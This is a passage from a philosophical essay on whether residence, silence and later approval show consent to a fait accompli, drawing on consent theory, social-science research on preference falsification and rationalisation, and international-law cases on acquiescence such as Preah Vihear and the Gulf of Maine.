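Puryear takes a more careful version of the last premise from the political philosopher Michael Otsuka, who asks whether someone finds his situation "positively attractive in absolute terms". A person who climbs a tree to escape a flood chooses to be there only because drowning is worse, so he doesn't meet this condition. The man in the locked room finds his situation attractive in itself, and Puryear thinks most citizens of liberal democracies do too.

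Otsuka does not rely on this test alone. Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, explains that Otsuka accepts Hume's objection to Locke's version of tacit consent, but thinks that better options for leaving would answer it. A dissenter might have a self-governed plot of land where he could live as well as he would among other people. Since many people could not bear such isolation, Otsuka also suggests a range of states that offer acceptable lives. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *libertarianism without inequality* adds that Otsuka's egalitarian distribution of resources is meant to answer Hume's objection that a poor peasant cannot afford to leave.

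Bertram doubts that being free to leave a state is enough to make it legitimate. Many people would call a theocracy with an Inquisition and a torture chamber illegitimate even if its subjects could leave, though Otsuka is willing to accept that it might have authority. In a comment on Bertram's post, Otsuka wrote that existing states systematically violate people's right not to be subject to political authority without their consent. He compared this to the right to keep one's kidney. Others might be justified in overriding that right to stop a disease from killing millions, but the kidney's owner would still not have agreed to give it.

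Beran and another defender of consent theory, Bernard Boxill, also published replies to Hume. Both hold that existing states would have to reform before they could claim authority from their residents' consent. Beran adds that the theory does not have to cover every adult, and is tenable if people could create states in which the vast majority consent. Hume could agree, since he says only that consent has very seldom been the foundation of government, not that it never could be. The peasant in Hume's example is still too poor to leave. Puryear, more boldly, thinks that many present-day democracies already have their residents' consent.

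### Exits that someone has removed

Simmons partly agrees with Puryear. In a passage that Puryear quotes, he allows that a woman may freely choose to spend the evening at home even if someone has secretly blocked her exits. But he denies that consent usually binds people who give it only because they have no other option, especially when others have removed their options to compel it. He also thinks a state exploits residents' vulnerability when it makes them choose between consenting and emigrating. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons calls residence and non-resistance "particularly feeble candidates" for tacit consent, partly because most people cannot resist a state and nobody can avoid living under one.

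A promise to a thug does not bind in the way a promise to a bodyguard does, so who removed the options seems to matter. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, offers an explanation based on two principles: people should not gain by violating others' rights or threatening to, and their victims should not lose by it. Suppose I push you into a deep hole and you agree to pay me a million pounds to lower a rope. If your agreement were effective, I would gain a right to the money by pushing you, so we treat it as ineffective.

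Puryear replies that people are exploited only if someone makes them do what they do not want to do. The man in the locked room would have walked in willingly to see his friend, so nobody has exploited him by locking the door. But an example from Hyams casts doubt on this. Alan wants Charlie's hammock and plans to offer £3 for it. He tells Betty he will punch her if she offers more than £2. Charlie, hearing no better offer, sells to Alan. Charlie may be content with £3, and nobody has forced him to do anything, yet Hyams thinks his consent is ineffective because Alan would otherwise profit from the threat to Betty.

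Even someone who thinks the sale should stand would not let Alan defend himself by saying that Charlie was pleased, because Charlie was pleased with the best of the offers Alan let him hear. Someone who carries out a fait accompli and then cites people's contentment may be in Alan's position if he prevented the alternatives they would have compared it with.

### A notice in the locked room

In the Barbados and party examples, somebody announced a condition that people could avoid by turning back or going home. In the locked room example, nobody could leave, but nobody had announced a condition. None of the examples in which Puryear finds consent has both an announced condition and no way to leave, although a resident who cannot leave his country faces both.

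Suppose the host hangs a notice in the locked room saying that anyone who stays past ten agrees to pay for the wine. The man has read the notice and knows the door is locked, but he is delighted to be with his friend and would stay even if it were open. At half past ten the host asks for the money. It is hard to see why the man should pay when he can reply that he wanted to stay but never wanted to buy wine, and that he could not refuse the wine alone or refuse both by leaving.

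A guest at the party might also announce at ten that he is staying but does not agree to the charge. The host can reasonably answer that a guest who doesn't accept the terms should go home. The host of the locked room cannot say this. Being able to leave therefore makes a person's staying voluntary and also gives him a way to reject the terms on which he may stay. Puryear shows that a person who is glad to stay can do so voluntarily even without an exit, but his gladness does not give him a way to reject the terms.

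The case is harder if the man has read the notice but doesn't know about the lock. He believes he could avoid paying by leaving, and he stays, so he may well think he has agreed. Perhaps he has, like the patient who signs without knowing about the drug. But the host knew that the man would be there at half past ten whatever he decided, and the host can hardly collect money based on a choice he had made sure would have no effect.

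This also bears on whether something a person could not have withheld can be a sign of anything. The patient's signature would have appeared on the form in any case, so the surgeon could not tell from the signature alone whether the patient meant it. He could tell if he knew that his assistant never used the drug. In the locked room, knowing about the lock does not help the host, because men who accept the terms and men who reject them all stay until someone opens the door. To distinguish them, he would need to look at whether they did something they were still free to do, such as trying the handle or telling him that they would not pay.

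### The glad passenger

Suppose the master of Hume's ship has brought three passengers aboard while they slept, and all three know they cannot get off. One has wanted to go to sea for years. He would have bought a ticket, and he would turn down a boat home if the master offered one.

An abducted passenger who is happy to be at sea stays voluntarily by Puryear's standard, and he passes Otsuka's test as well. He may also forgive the abduction, which would give up his complaint about it. But he can still object when the master orders him to scrub the deck. Puryear says in a note that he is claiming only that most residents willingly remain in their state, not that they willingly accept its authority. He connects the two by saying residents should know that remaining is a way of consenting. But they can know this only if it is true, and a passenger's enjoyment of the voyage does not make staying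 on board a way of accepting orders.

Another of Hyams's examples fits the master well. A thief takes a fishing boat that has lain idle for months and catches a lot of fish. The owner loses nothing if the thief returns the boat undamaged, but the thief should not keep the fish. Likewise, the abduction may leave the glad passenger no worse off, but it should not give the master a right to command him.

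The glad passenger can nevertheless consent. The master could ask him to join the crew and make clear that he will be fed and carried to port whatever he answers. If he says yes, he has agreed to obey, though he still cannot leave the ship. He needed a way to refuse the master's command, and he can have that in the middle of the ocean. Hyams would also accept this agreement, because he thinks a wrong undermines consent only if it makes the consent involuntary, most plausibly by leaving the person no reasonable alternative.

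### The resigned passenger

Another passenger wants to go home. He shouts for a day, finds he cannot reach the boats, and gives up. He then eats his meals and is polite to the master. Simmons and Puryear agree that he has not consented, since he stays only because he cannot leave. Puryear quotes Rousseau, who says that residence implies consent only in a free state, because elsewhere family, property, necessity or violence may keep a man in a country against his will.

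But people seldom stay purely resigned. After a few months the passenger thinks less about home and has come to like the cook. Locke held that our only motive for continuing in the same state is present satisfaction with it, and that the motive for change is always some uneasiness. If so, the passenger is satisfied once his uneasiness fades. If inertia also counts as wanting to be somewhere, he now wants to be on the ship, and he would then have begun to consent at about the time he gave up hope.

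Otsuka's test gives a better answer than asking whether the passenger would leave if he could. Suppose that after two years the master offers him a boat, and he declines it because his job has gone, someone else lives in his house and his friends think he is dead. He now prefers the ship, and would stay if every exit were open. But he may find life on board attractive only in comparison with returning to nothing, and the master is responsible for leaving him with nothing to return to.

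The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* notes that some commentators doubt that the man in the locked room is kept there by his will, since the lock would have kept him there anyway. One reply is that his staying has two causes, his wish and the lock, either of which would have been enough. This may be right about the glad passenger, but the two causes are harder to separate for someone who has grown used to the ship, because being unable to leave helped produce the wish to stay.

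### The conditioned passenger

The third passenger woke up furious, but the master drugged his water, and the passenger is now as happy as the first. He sincerely says that he loves the ship, and he finds it attractive in absolute terms, so Otsuka's test does not distinguish him from the first passenger.

Puryear accepts that a person is not free and does not stay voluntarily if someone has produced his wishes by bypassing or overriding his reason, so that he no longer responds properly to reasons for leaving. For example, an oppressive state might condition people until they no longer saw its oppressiveness as a reason to flee. Puryear thinks that ordinary patriotic education does not go this far. Children who pledge allegiance to the flag and sing the national anthem can still grow up to notice what is wrong with their country.

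Simmons gives the example of a brainwashed political prisoner who comes to feel exactly the obligations his tormentors insisted he had. He draws a broader conclusion than Puryear. If people's approval could give a state the right to rule, a state could acquire that right by misleading or indoctrinating them, or because they were foolish. Simmons therefore thinks we must look at how the state has dealt with its subjects rather than at how they feel about it.

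A master can also make people content without damaging their reason. Suppose he prints the ship's only newspaper and falsely reports in it every week that plague has closed the ports. A passenger who reads this and decides he is better off at sea is reasoning well from what he has been told. He responds to reasons, so Puryear's account of manipulation does not cover his case, though he would want to go home at once if he knew the truth.

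Hyams discusses a similar case in which the problem is missing information. Harry burns Sally's newspaper, which stops her from learning that house prices have crashed, and then sells her his house at the old price. Her agreement is ineffective because Harry brought it about by destroying her property. Hyams finds it harder to judge cases where someone merely lies or keeps quiet, since they depend on what information people have a right to. On one view they have no right even to the truth, on another they have a right not to be misled, and on a third they have a right to be told relevant facts. The passengers have a strong claim at least not to be misled, because the master brought them aboard and controls everything they can learn about the shore.

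## What silence shows about what people want

The defender of a fait accompli can argue that people don't mind it, since few complain, even if their silence isn't consent. This is a claim about their attitudes, which Simmons distinguishes from the act of consenting. Silence supports the claim only if people who disapproved would have been less likely to stay silent than people who approved.

### How much one silent person tells us

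Suppose half the population approves of the worldwide halt and half opposes it. We pick someone at random and learn that she has done nothing to resist. How likely is it that she approves?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once we know how often supporters and opponents stay silent. Nobody has measured this for a worldwide halt, so the figures here are only illustrative. If resistance is hopeless, perhaps 99 percent of supporters and 97 percent of opponents stay silent. Out of a thousand supporters and a thousand opponents, that makes 990 silent supporters and 970 silent opponents, so the chance that a silent person approves is

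990 / (990 + 970) ≈ 50.5%.

Before we knew that she was silent, the chance was 50 percent, so her silence has told us almost nothing. Now suppose that dissent is safe and might do some good, and only 30 percent of opponents stay silent. The chance becomes

990 / (990 + 300) ≈ 77%.

Supporters behave the same way in both cases. The difference comes entirely from what opponents would have done, which we can't learn by looking at the silent person.

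The silence of nearly everyone is better evidence of approval than the silence of one person only where dissent is safe. If 98 percent of the population is silent under the second set of figures, about 99 percent must approve, because otherwise many more opponents would speak up. Under the first set, between 97 and 99 percent of people will be silent whatever the population thinks, so any estimate of approval depends on knowing the opponents' rate of silence exactly. Silence of 98 percent implies an even split if 97 percent of opponents stay silent, but it implies that nobody approves if 98 percent of them do.

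Silence can even be evidence against approval, because under some governments people can safely praise the ruler but not criticise him. Suppose that 60 percent of supporters cheer in public and the other 40 percent say nothing, while 97 percent of opponents still say nothing. The chance that a silent person is a supporter then falls to about 29 percent. In Brito Vieira, Jung and colleagues' *The Nature of Silence and its Democratic Possibilities*, an exchange among political theorists, the historian Theo Jung sets the Latin maxim about silence and consent beside a French saying that the people's silence is a lesson to kings. Either saying can be right, depending on what people could safely have said.

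Another contributor to the exchange, Sean Gray, doubts that observers can tell whether silence is freely chosen. He discusses a story by Albert Camus in which workers return to their jobs after a failed strike and don't speak to their employer. The employer thinks they are sulking, but they are silent because they have lost and have nothing left to say. *Representing Silence in Politics* replies that some silences are clear enough, such as a congregation's silence when the priest asks whether anyone knows of a legal reason the couple cannot marry. The two positions are compatible. A guest who knew that the groom already had a wife would probably speak up, so the congregation's silence is good evidence that nobody present knows of such a reason. The strikers would have gone quiet whether they had forgiven their employer or hated him, so their silence doesn't show how they felt about him.

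### Why opponents stay silent

If so many opponents may be silent, we need some account of why. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls one cause preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person privately holds. In his model a person's private preference is the position he would take in a secret ballot, and two things determine what he says in public:

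V = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is his private preference and y is the one he expresses. R is what he gains or loses through other people's reactions to y. N is what he gets from his integrity. N is largest when y equals x and falls as the two move apart. He supports the government in public as long as the rewards outweigh the discomfort of pretending.

His opinion of the government's policies affects this formula only through that discomfort. Kuran leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one person has almost no influence on whether it changes and knows this. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer and brings more company, while the rewards for supporting the government shrink. Each person therefore changes sides once the opposition reaches a certain size, and that size is smaller for people who dislike the government more. Someone's public support shows only that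 the opposition is not yet large enough for him to switch.

Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise even people with excellent information. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for another country to take him in when his French visa ran out.

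Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). According to the magazine Commonweal, elections in East Germany had traditionally produced 99 percent approval for the regime, and in the spring of 1989 a church youth group in the town of Plauen set out to check the count. By the end of that year, communist governments had fallen across the region. Kuran argues that people who hid their dislike of these governments misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed, which gave the governments an "aura of invincibility".

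Some governments deliberately preserved the mutual ignorance that Hume thought kept usurpers in power. Kuran cites a Czechoslovak opinion research bulletin that reminded researchers in every issue not to show it even to their friends.

Whether people protest also depends on how likely they think they are to succeed. Drawing on surveys from 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp suggests that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. If so, some of them protested because they were too hopeful, and might have stayed at home with the same opinions if they had judged their chances accurately.

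The theory is easier to apply after people reveal their views than before. We know that many East Germans had been hiding their opposition because they later expressed it openly. When a country stays quiet for fifty years, its people may be content or may only be pretending, and the theory is consistent with both. Silence alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a population secretly hates its rulers or that it loves them.

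### One person with a different threshold

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that two crowds with nearly identical attitudes can behave very differently. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. It reflects what the person stands to gain and lose, so people with the same threshold may have different politics.

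Granovetter imagines a hundred people in a square where a riot may break out. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and there is one person for each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot.

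The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching one troublemaker, though ninety-nine of the hundred people are the same. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes in the group than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave reduces this sensitivity in such cascades. In Granovetter's second crowd, for example, somebody with a threshold of 2 might join one rioter on impulse, and the riot would continue. So we shouldn't assume that every quiet population is one person away from revolt. Granovetter's conclusion still holds, though, because a crowd can stay quiet for reasons other than contentment.

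A riot may also achieve something if enough people join, as a revolt against Hume's usurper would. But no number of protesters could reverse some faits accomplis. Once a company has demolished a listed building, people who wanted only to save it have no reason to protest, even if they had very low thresholds for joining a protest while it was standing. They would stop protesting without having changed their minds about the demolition.

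### Asking people without making them answer

Since silence is poor evidence of what people want, the obvious remedy is to ask them. Gray quotes the philosopher Rae Langton's remark that there is "probably no substitute for asking". *Representing Silence in Politics* gives the example of a 2017 survey in which 82 percent of Americans favoured paid maternity leave, although Congress had for years kept it off the agenda as if the public hardly cared.

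People who are afraid, however, may lie to a pollster as readily as they keep quiet in public. Researchers therefore use list experiments, which let people reveal an opinion without stating it. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) describes one from January 2015 that measured support for the Russian president. A randomly chosen half of the respondents saw a list of three politicians and said how many they supported, but not which ones. The other half saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 percent supported Putin, although interviewers could not tell which individuals did. When asked directly, 86 percent said they supported him, which suggests that few people were lying.

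Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their experiment between November 2020 and June 2022, with about 1,600 people in each of the earlier waves, and reported the results in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* (2023). The gap was now much larger and, taken at face value, meant that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than polls suggested. But the experiment also showed lower support for figures whom Russians could safely like or dislike, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the Communist candidate Pavel Grudinin.

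| Date | Person | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% or 79%, depending on the list |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% or 44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% |
| March 2021 | Alexei Navalny | 22% | 23% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% or 55% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% or 23% |

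Russians probably weren't afraid to admit disliking Castro. Frye and colleagues think that people tend to undercount on longer lists, which they call artificial deflation. If the same error affects Putin's figures, he may be about as popular as the polls suggest. They favour this interpretation but are not certain of it. If lists make everyone look less popular, then Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had arrested that January, had more support than Russians admitted, because his list figure matched his direct one.

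The method can also err the other way. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) found that a similar list experiment with online samples overstated Putin's support. In the face-to-face surveys, only 43 to 54 percent of the people approached cooperated. If those who refused were more hostile to Putin than those who took part, no wording of the question would reveal it.

Someone studying a fait accompli can't take a gap between two measures as proof that people are hiding something. Without the results for Castro and Brezhnev, the researchers say, they might have made strong and possibly wrong claims about how many Russians were lying. Even a perfect list experiment wouldn't settle what a quiet population wants. It would remove the fear of giving an honest answer, but people who think an act is irreversible may truthfully say they no longer object to it.

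### Liking what has already happened

Psychologists have found two opposite reactions to restrictions. People sometimes want a thing more because it is forbidden, which is called reactance. At other times they decide the restriction is a good idea or that they never much wanted the thing, which is called rationalisation. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the reaction depends on whether the restriction seems final.

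In one experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those who thought it merely likely viewed them less favourably. The second difference was only marginally significant overall, but both were clear among frequent drivers, who had most to lose, and neither appeared among infrequent drivers.

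The students might have reasoned that a law nobody could stop must be a good one. To test this, the researchers asked 258 American residents about a ban on using phones while driving, and told half of them that it was planned for India. Among the rest, people who thought the ban was certain said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them, while those who thought it was only probable said that it mattered more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was for India. This suggests that people were adjusting to what they expected to happen to them, and weren't just inferring that the policy was sensible.

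In both experiments, people only read about modest rules. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* describes later work by the psychologist Kristin Laurin on real changes. She surveyed 29 San Francisco residents shortly before a ban on plastic water bottles began and 50 in the following week, and the second group liked the ban better. The samples were tiny, and the two groups may have differed to begin with. She also surveyed 127 Ontario smokers two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and another 121 two days after it. The later group recalled having smoked less in those places.

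Her largest study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the three days afterwards, nearly twice as many participants became more positive about him as became more negative. This held even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and disapproved of his performance at the inauguration. Participants had known for more than two months that he would be president, so the change seems to have come from his actually taking office.

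The Ontario result matters most for anyone who hopes to defend a fait accompli by asking people afterwards what they would have said beforehand. A smoker who now remembers hardly ever smoking on patios will sincerely report that he wouldn't have objected to the ban. Hypothetical consent is already difficult to establish, and it is harder when the change has altered the memories people use to answer.

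However, people can come to accept a change after the event without deceiving themselves. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm found in seven studies that people resist restrictive rules much more before they take effect than afterwards. They used surveys on workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands. In experiments in Britain and Germany, they told half the participants that a measure such as a vaccine mandate or a meat tax was about to begin, and the other half that it had been in place for a year. The second group felt less restricted and thought more about the benefits to society. When the researchers stressed those benefits in advance, people were less inclined to reject a measure.

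On this account, people's earlier opinion may be the distorted one, because they are preoccupied with what they are about to lose. This possibility gives defenders of an imposed change a better argument than Laurin's studies do. But the argument still relies on people endorsing the change afterwards, and people who are calm after a year may have been furious on the first day.

Stockholm seems to combine both explanations. In 2006 the city ran a trial of about seven months in which it charged drivers to enter the centre, and then held a referendum. Roughly a third of residents supported the charge before the trial. A narrow majority of the city's voters backed it in the referendum, and support reached about 70 percent within a few years of the charge becoming permanent in 2007. Some residents may have been rationalising, but they had also seen traffic across the charging boundary fall by about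 a fifth.

Politicians with unpopular plans often take hope from Stockholm, which shows that early opposition can be a poor guide to what people will think later. But the trial was hardly a fait accompli, because it had an end date and voters could refuse to bring the charge back. Support therefore first rose while the outcome was still open, when the 2012 experiments would lead us to expect resistance, so learning from experience is a more likely explanation. The later rise is harder to interpret because the charge was permanent by then.

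Attitudes can also shift when people have had no choice. An old theory holds that people who argue for something they disagree with will change their opinion to match, but only if they feel they argued for it freely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large replication by many laboratories in which opinions changed whether or not participants had acted by choice. Someone's later agreement is therefore poor evidence that they were free at the time.

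Laurin and her colleagues warn that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, such as the American government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. That case is untested, and bans on bottles and patio smoking are a weak basis for predicting how people would respond to it. Still, if approval tends to rise after good and bad changes alike, then by Bayes' rule we can infer little from a rise about whether a change was good or bad. It would then be ordinary for the resigned passenger to come to like the cook, and the master who abducted him could have relied on that.

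### Yielding because reversal costs too much

Seizures of territory by states give some of the clearest evidence that a victim can let a fait accompli stand without approving of it. The political scientist Dan Altman found 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which one state seized territory from another, and only 13 in which a publicly declared threat persuaded a state to hand territory over. The seizing state usually takes a limited piece of land, and the victim must either accept the loss or start a larger fight to recover it. Some victims fight, but many decide that an island or a strip of border isn't worth a war.

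A government that plans to seize territory as a fait accompli looks for land that the victim probably won't fight for, so victims yield more often than they would if attackers picked targets at random. When a victim yields, we can infer that the attacker predicted its response correctly, but not that it was willing to give up the land. The attacker would have chosen the same target if the victim hated losing the land but would have lost too much by fighting to get it back.

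Unlike Hume's frightened subjects, governments can usually say what they think while they yield. Ukraine ordered its troops out of Crimea in March 2014 without fighting a war for the peninsula, but it condemned the Russian annexation throughout. Without that condemnation, we might have taken the withdrawal for acceptance.

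## How international law treats a state's failure to protest

Ukraine also had a legal reason to condemn the annexation. Under international law, a state that says nothing about an act affecting its rights can lose its claim, even if it had no part in the act. Lawyers usually shorten their maxim about silence and consent, which in full is *Qui tacet consentire videtur si loqui debuisset ac potuisset* (someone who keeps silent seems to consent if he ought to have spoken and was able to). People who walk past a street trader have no duty to answer him, and the subjects of Hume's usurper could not safely speak, so neither group meets both conditions.

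### A map that nobody questioned

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, quoted the full maxim in *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Cambodia v. Thailand)* (1962), when it decided who owned a ruined temple on a promontory in the Dangrek mountains. In 1904 France, which conducted Cambodia's foreign relations, had agreed with Siam, now Thailand, that the frontier there would follow the watershed. A joint commission was to fix the exact line. An officer surveyed the range, but the commission stopped meeting before anyone had finished a map.

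Siam lacked the means to map the frontier and had asked French officers to do it. They completed eleven maps late in 1907, and the next year France delivered fifty sets to the Siamese legation in Paris. One map showed the temple on the Cambodian side. Spender (1962), an Australian judge who dissented, concluded that this was a mistake. The mapmakers had drawn a river north of a mountain instead of south of it, which moved the frontier by up to two kilometres.

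The majority did not decide where the true watershed lay. They accepted that the map was not binding when it appeared, because the commission had never approved it, so the case depended on whether Siam had adopted it afterwards. Thailand argued that it had at most failed to object. The majority replied that the circumstances called for some reaction within a reasonable time, and that by not reacting Siam had acquiesced. Siam's foreign minister had seen the maps, as had its interior minister, Prince Damrong, who thanked the French and asked for fifteen more sets for provincial governors.

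Thailand did not question the map with France or Cambodia until 1958, and the majority listed earlier occasions when it could have done so. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Wellington Koo (1962) explained each silence differently.

| Occasion | What Siam or Thailand did | The majority's view | Wellington Koo's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909: a joint commission agreed how to spell place names on the maps | Its members did not mention the frontier line | Siam again raised no objection | The commission's task was spelling, not checking frontiers |
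| 1925 and 1937: treaties with France confirmed the existing frontiers | It made no reservation, though its own survey of 1934–35 had shown a discrepancy | It accepted the line, even if it thought the line was wrong | The treaties were mainly about trade and mentioned frontiers only in general terms |
| 1930: a French official received Prince Damrong at the temple under a French flag | It did not protest | It tacitly recognised Cambodia's sovereignty | It feared that a protest would cost it more land |
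| 1947: an international commission heard Thailand's complaints about its frontiers | It complained about other regions and filed a map showing the temple in Cambodia | It missed an outstanding opportunity | It was asking for whole provinces, and the temple was not in issue |
| 1949–54: France and then Cambodia sent notes about Thai guards at the temple | It sent no substantive reply but kept the guards there | It was not prepared to deny the claim diplomatically | The guards showed that it still claimed the temple |

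The majority found that Siam had accepted the line in 1908–09. They added that, even if this were doubtful, Thailand could no longer deny that it had consented. It had enjoyed the benefits of the 1904 treaty for fifty years, if only a stable frontier, while France and Cambodia relied on its acceptance. This second ground resembles the estoppel that defeated the Lesters' claim to a right of way, and it applies whether or not Thailand ever agreed.

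The Court ruled for Cambodia by nine votes to three. The judgment settled who had the right to the temple, but soldiers from both sides died in fighting over the surrounding land between 2008 and 2011. In a paper on the dissents, the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) still points out that only twelve of the Court's fifteen judges heard the case.

The map was not a fait accompli when Siam received it. The area was almost deserted, France had built nothing there, and a letter to Paris might have led someone to check the line. Siam's silence in 1908 was therefore more like the board's silence about a sale the buyer is still willing to cancel. Objecting became harder as the years passed, which is partly why the majority gave so much weight to the early silence.

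### Why Siam might have kept quiet

The majority thought Siam's silence in 1930 had only two possible explanations. Either Siam did not believe it owned the temple, or it decided not to assert its claim, which they also treated as accepting France's. They left out the possibility that Siam believed it owned the temple but was afraid to say so.

Prince Damrong's daughter, who was with him at the temple, said he privately thought the French display "impudent" and suggested that the French official change out of his uniform. She explained that he did not ask his government to protest because people generally believed a protest would only give France an excuse to seize more territory. She recalled that French gunboats had entered the river at Bangkok and that France had seized the town of Chanthaburi. Wellington Koo found her explanation natural and thought most Asian states had had similar experiences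 with Western powers.

Spender found evidence of Siam's fear of France in French documents written decades before the trial. In March 1907 the head of the French side of the commission reported that the Siamese mistrusted France and felt a "dread of possible military action". Spender thought it would be unjust to judge Siam by standards suited to powerful European states. Siam could have checked the map only by making its own survey, and France knew that Siam lacked the technical means to do so.

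Fear is a good explanation for Thailand's silence in 1930, but a poor one for its silence in 1947, when it was willing to ask France for whole provinces. By then, Thai guards had been at the temple for several years, so Thailand may have thought it had nothing to ask for. The guards are surely better evidence of what Thailand wanted than its failure to answer letters. The majority's preference for diplomatic statements makes more sense if the purpose is to let other states know where they stand, because the guards did not make Thailand's position clear to France, which had to write in 1949 to ask why they were there.

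Spender also regarded acquiescence as only evidence, which a court must weigh against everything else it knows. In his view, a state loses the right to contest a situation only if it has clearly represented that it accepts the situation, another state was entitled to rely on this and did, and the reliance harmed that other state or benefited the first. He found that France had relied on its own surveyors. When France claimed the temple in 1949, it cited the treaty of 1907 and did not mention Siam's silence. This is a strong objection to the majority's second ground, because if France would have acted the same way whatever Siam said, Siam's silence did not mislead it.

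### How long and how clear the silence must be

In the Gulf of Maine case, a chamber of the ICJ (1984) was less willing to find consent in silence. From 1964, Canada issued permits for oil and gas exploration on part of Georges Bank, a large shallow area of the Atlantic that the United States also claimed. American officials asked about two of the permits in 1965. In August 1966, Canada's foreign ministry told the American embassy that it was using a median line between the two countries. The United States proposed talks in May 1968 but did not state until November 1969 that it "cannot acquiesce" in any Canadian authorisation of exploration there.

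Canada argued that a government tacitly accepts a claim that it knows or should know about and does not protest. The chamber treated acquiescence as tacit recognition, shown through a state's own conduct, that "the other party may interpret as consent". It distinguished acquiescence from estoppel, which also requires that someone was harmed by relying on the conduct. Because the definition of acquiescence concerns how the other party may interpret the silence, a state could acquiesce without intending to, much as Edward thinks his daydreaming board member consents.

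The chamber nevertheless required "clear and consistent acceptance", and did not find it. It thought the Americans had been imprudent and that Canada might have had reasonable grounds to hope they would accept its position, but their silence had been brief and their conduct unclear. Canada also could not rely on a 1965 letter from a mid-level official in the Department of the Interior, who was dealing with a technical matter and had no authority to settle a boundary. Canada cited an earlier case in which other states had tolerated Norway's method of drawing its sea limits, but Norway had applied that method for some seventy years.

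In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated both conditions of the maxim in modern terms in its conclusions on customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. When states fail to react to a practice over time, their inaction can be evidence that they accept it as law, provided they "were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction". The Commission explained that a state must have known of the practice, or the practice must have been so public that we can assume the state knew, and the state must have had enough time and ability to act. This conclusion concerns how general rules arise rather than how one state loses a claim to territory, but the inference from silence to acceptance is the same.

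In Somalia v. Kenya (2021), the ICJ considered a state's ability to react. Kenya argued that Somalia had accepted a sea boundary by not protesting for many years. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the Court used the Gulf of Maine definition of acquiescence. It found no compelling evidence that Somalia had acquiesced, and took into account that civil war had left the country without a fully working government between 1991 and 2005. Siam had a working government in 1930, but if its fears were justified, it was hardly better able to react.

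### Claims that silence cannot lose

A powerful state could exploit these rules by attacking a weaker one, frightening it into silence and then treating the silence as acceptance. International law partly prevents this by treating coercion differently from other defects in consent. Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) denies legal effect to consent obtained by coercing a state's representative. Article 52 voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

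Under Article 45 of the same convention, a state can lose the right to object to a treaty if it learns that it signed because of an error, a fraud or the bribery of its negotiator, but goes on treating the treaty as valid. Its conduct then counts as acquiescence. The rule does not apply to coercion, which Articles 51 and 52 cover, so a coerced state does not lose its objection by staying quiet. Locke said much the same about extorted promises.

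Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty only if it was procured by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter, so a treaty that an aggressor signs after losing a war can still be valid. The governments that drafted the convention also declined to cover economic and political pressure, which they condemned in a separate declaration, so a state that gives in because a neighbour threatens to ruin its trade has much less protection.

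According to the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), no state may recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on aggression that states cannot agree to set aside. The Commission explains in its commentary that the responsible state cannot settle the matter by inducing its victim to recognise the result, because the breach concerns the international community as a whole. In March 2014 the United Nations General Assembly called on states not to recognise any change in the status of Crimea. Even if Ukraine had kept silent about Crimea, or Russia had pressed it into signing the territory away, other states would still have had a duty not to recognise the annexation.

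### Protests that changed nothing on the ground

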